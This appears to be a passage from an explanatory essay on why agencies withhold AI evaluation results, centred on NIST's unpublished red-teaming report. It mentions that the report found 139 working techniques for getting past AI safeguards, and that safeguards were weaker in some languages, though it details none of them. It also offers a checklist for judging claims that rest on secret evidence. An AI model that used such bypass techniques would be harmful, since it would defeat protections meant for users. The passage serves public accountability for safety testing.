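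NIST never published the report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected opposition to diversity topics. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so the problem may not be specific to one administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, and the account comes entirely from people who have their own views on the matter.

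It would have been reasonable to keep the list of 139 working techniques secret, since it would help people who want to misuse the systems. But that doesn't explain why NIST withheld everything else. It could have given the companies the techniques and published the number of successes, the kinds of fault, and the finding that safeguards can be weaker in some languages. Publishing the criticism of NIST's framework would have helped testers without endangering anyone. By July 2025 the administration was calling for this kind of testing in its own AI plan, and the people who had to do it could have used the results.

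One way to recognise secrecy that protects an institution is to ask who publication would harm, and how. Another expert can test an answer like "An attacker could use this prompt", but not one like "The timing is difficult". Withholding harmless parts along with the dangerous ones is also suspicious, as when officials kept the August framework for the NSA's review private although it was unclassified. Reviewers can also check whether an agency publishes faults in foreign models but withholds similar ones in domestic models. If it does, it is probably not basing its decisions on danger alone.

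Agencies can make it harder to withhold results for political reasons by setting a publication date before the results are in. If officials miss the date, they should have to explain why to someone outside the agency, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

### A checklist for results that rest on secret evidence

Readers can judge a good deal about a result without seeing the evidence. The table applies six checks to the two cryptography statements.

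| Check | What to ask | Agencies' statement, 2 December | Review group's statement, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which risks and systems does the conclusion cover? | "Some" cryptography in use, unnamed | Anthropic's lattice results, mainly as they affect ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| Access | What did the assessors see, and for how long? | They consulted the companies; no public detail on what they saw | Anthropic's results, which several members had for two weeks |
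| Model version | Which version did the work, and is it the one people now use? | No model named | An unreleased Claude; this matters little because others can check the proofs |
| Reviewers | Who checked the conclusion, and do they depend on the company or agency? | No outside reviewer named | A panel of 21 cryptographers, reviewing at Anthropic's encouragement, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) |
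| Redactions | Who chose them, and why? | Apparently unexplained | The papers are public, but Anthropic's failed attempts may not all be |
| Doubt | How sure are the assessors, and what would change their minds? | A "current assessment", with no probability | An "initial" assessment that expects the attack to improve |

The model version matters much more when the result concerns a model's own abilities, because findings from January's version may not hold for the one released in March. For such results, readers should also ask whether the safeguards were on during the test.

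A developer or agency can usually answer all six of these points without revealing a secret, so a reader who finds several missing should ask for them before relying on the result, and should doubt the result more if they refuse. A conclusion can still be true when a point is missing, and the agencies may well be right about encryption.
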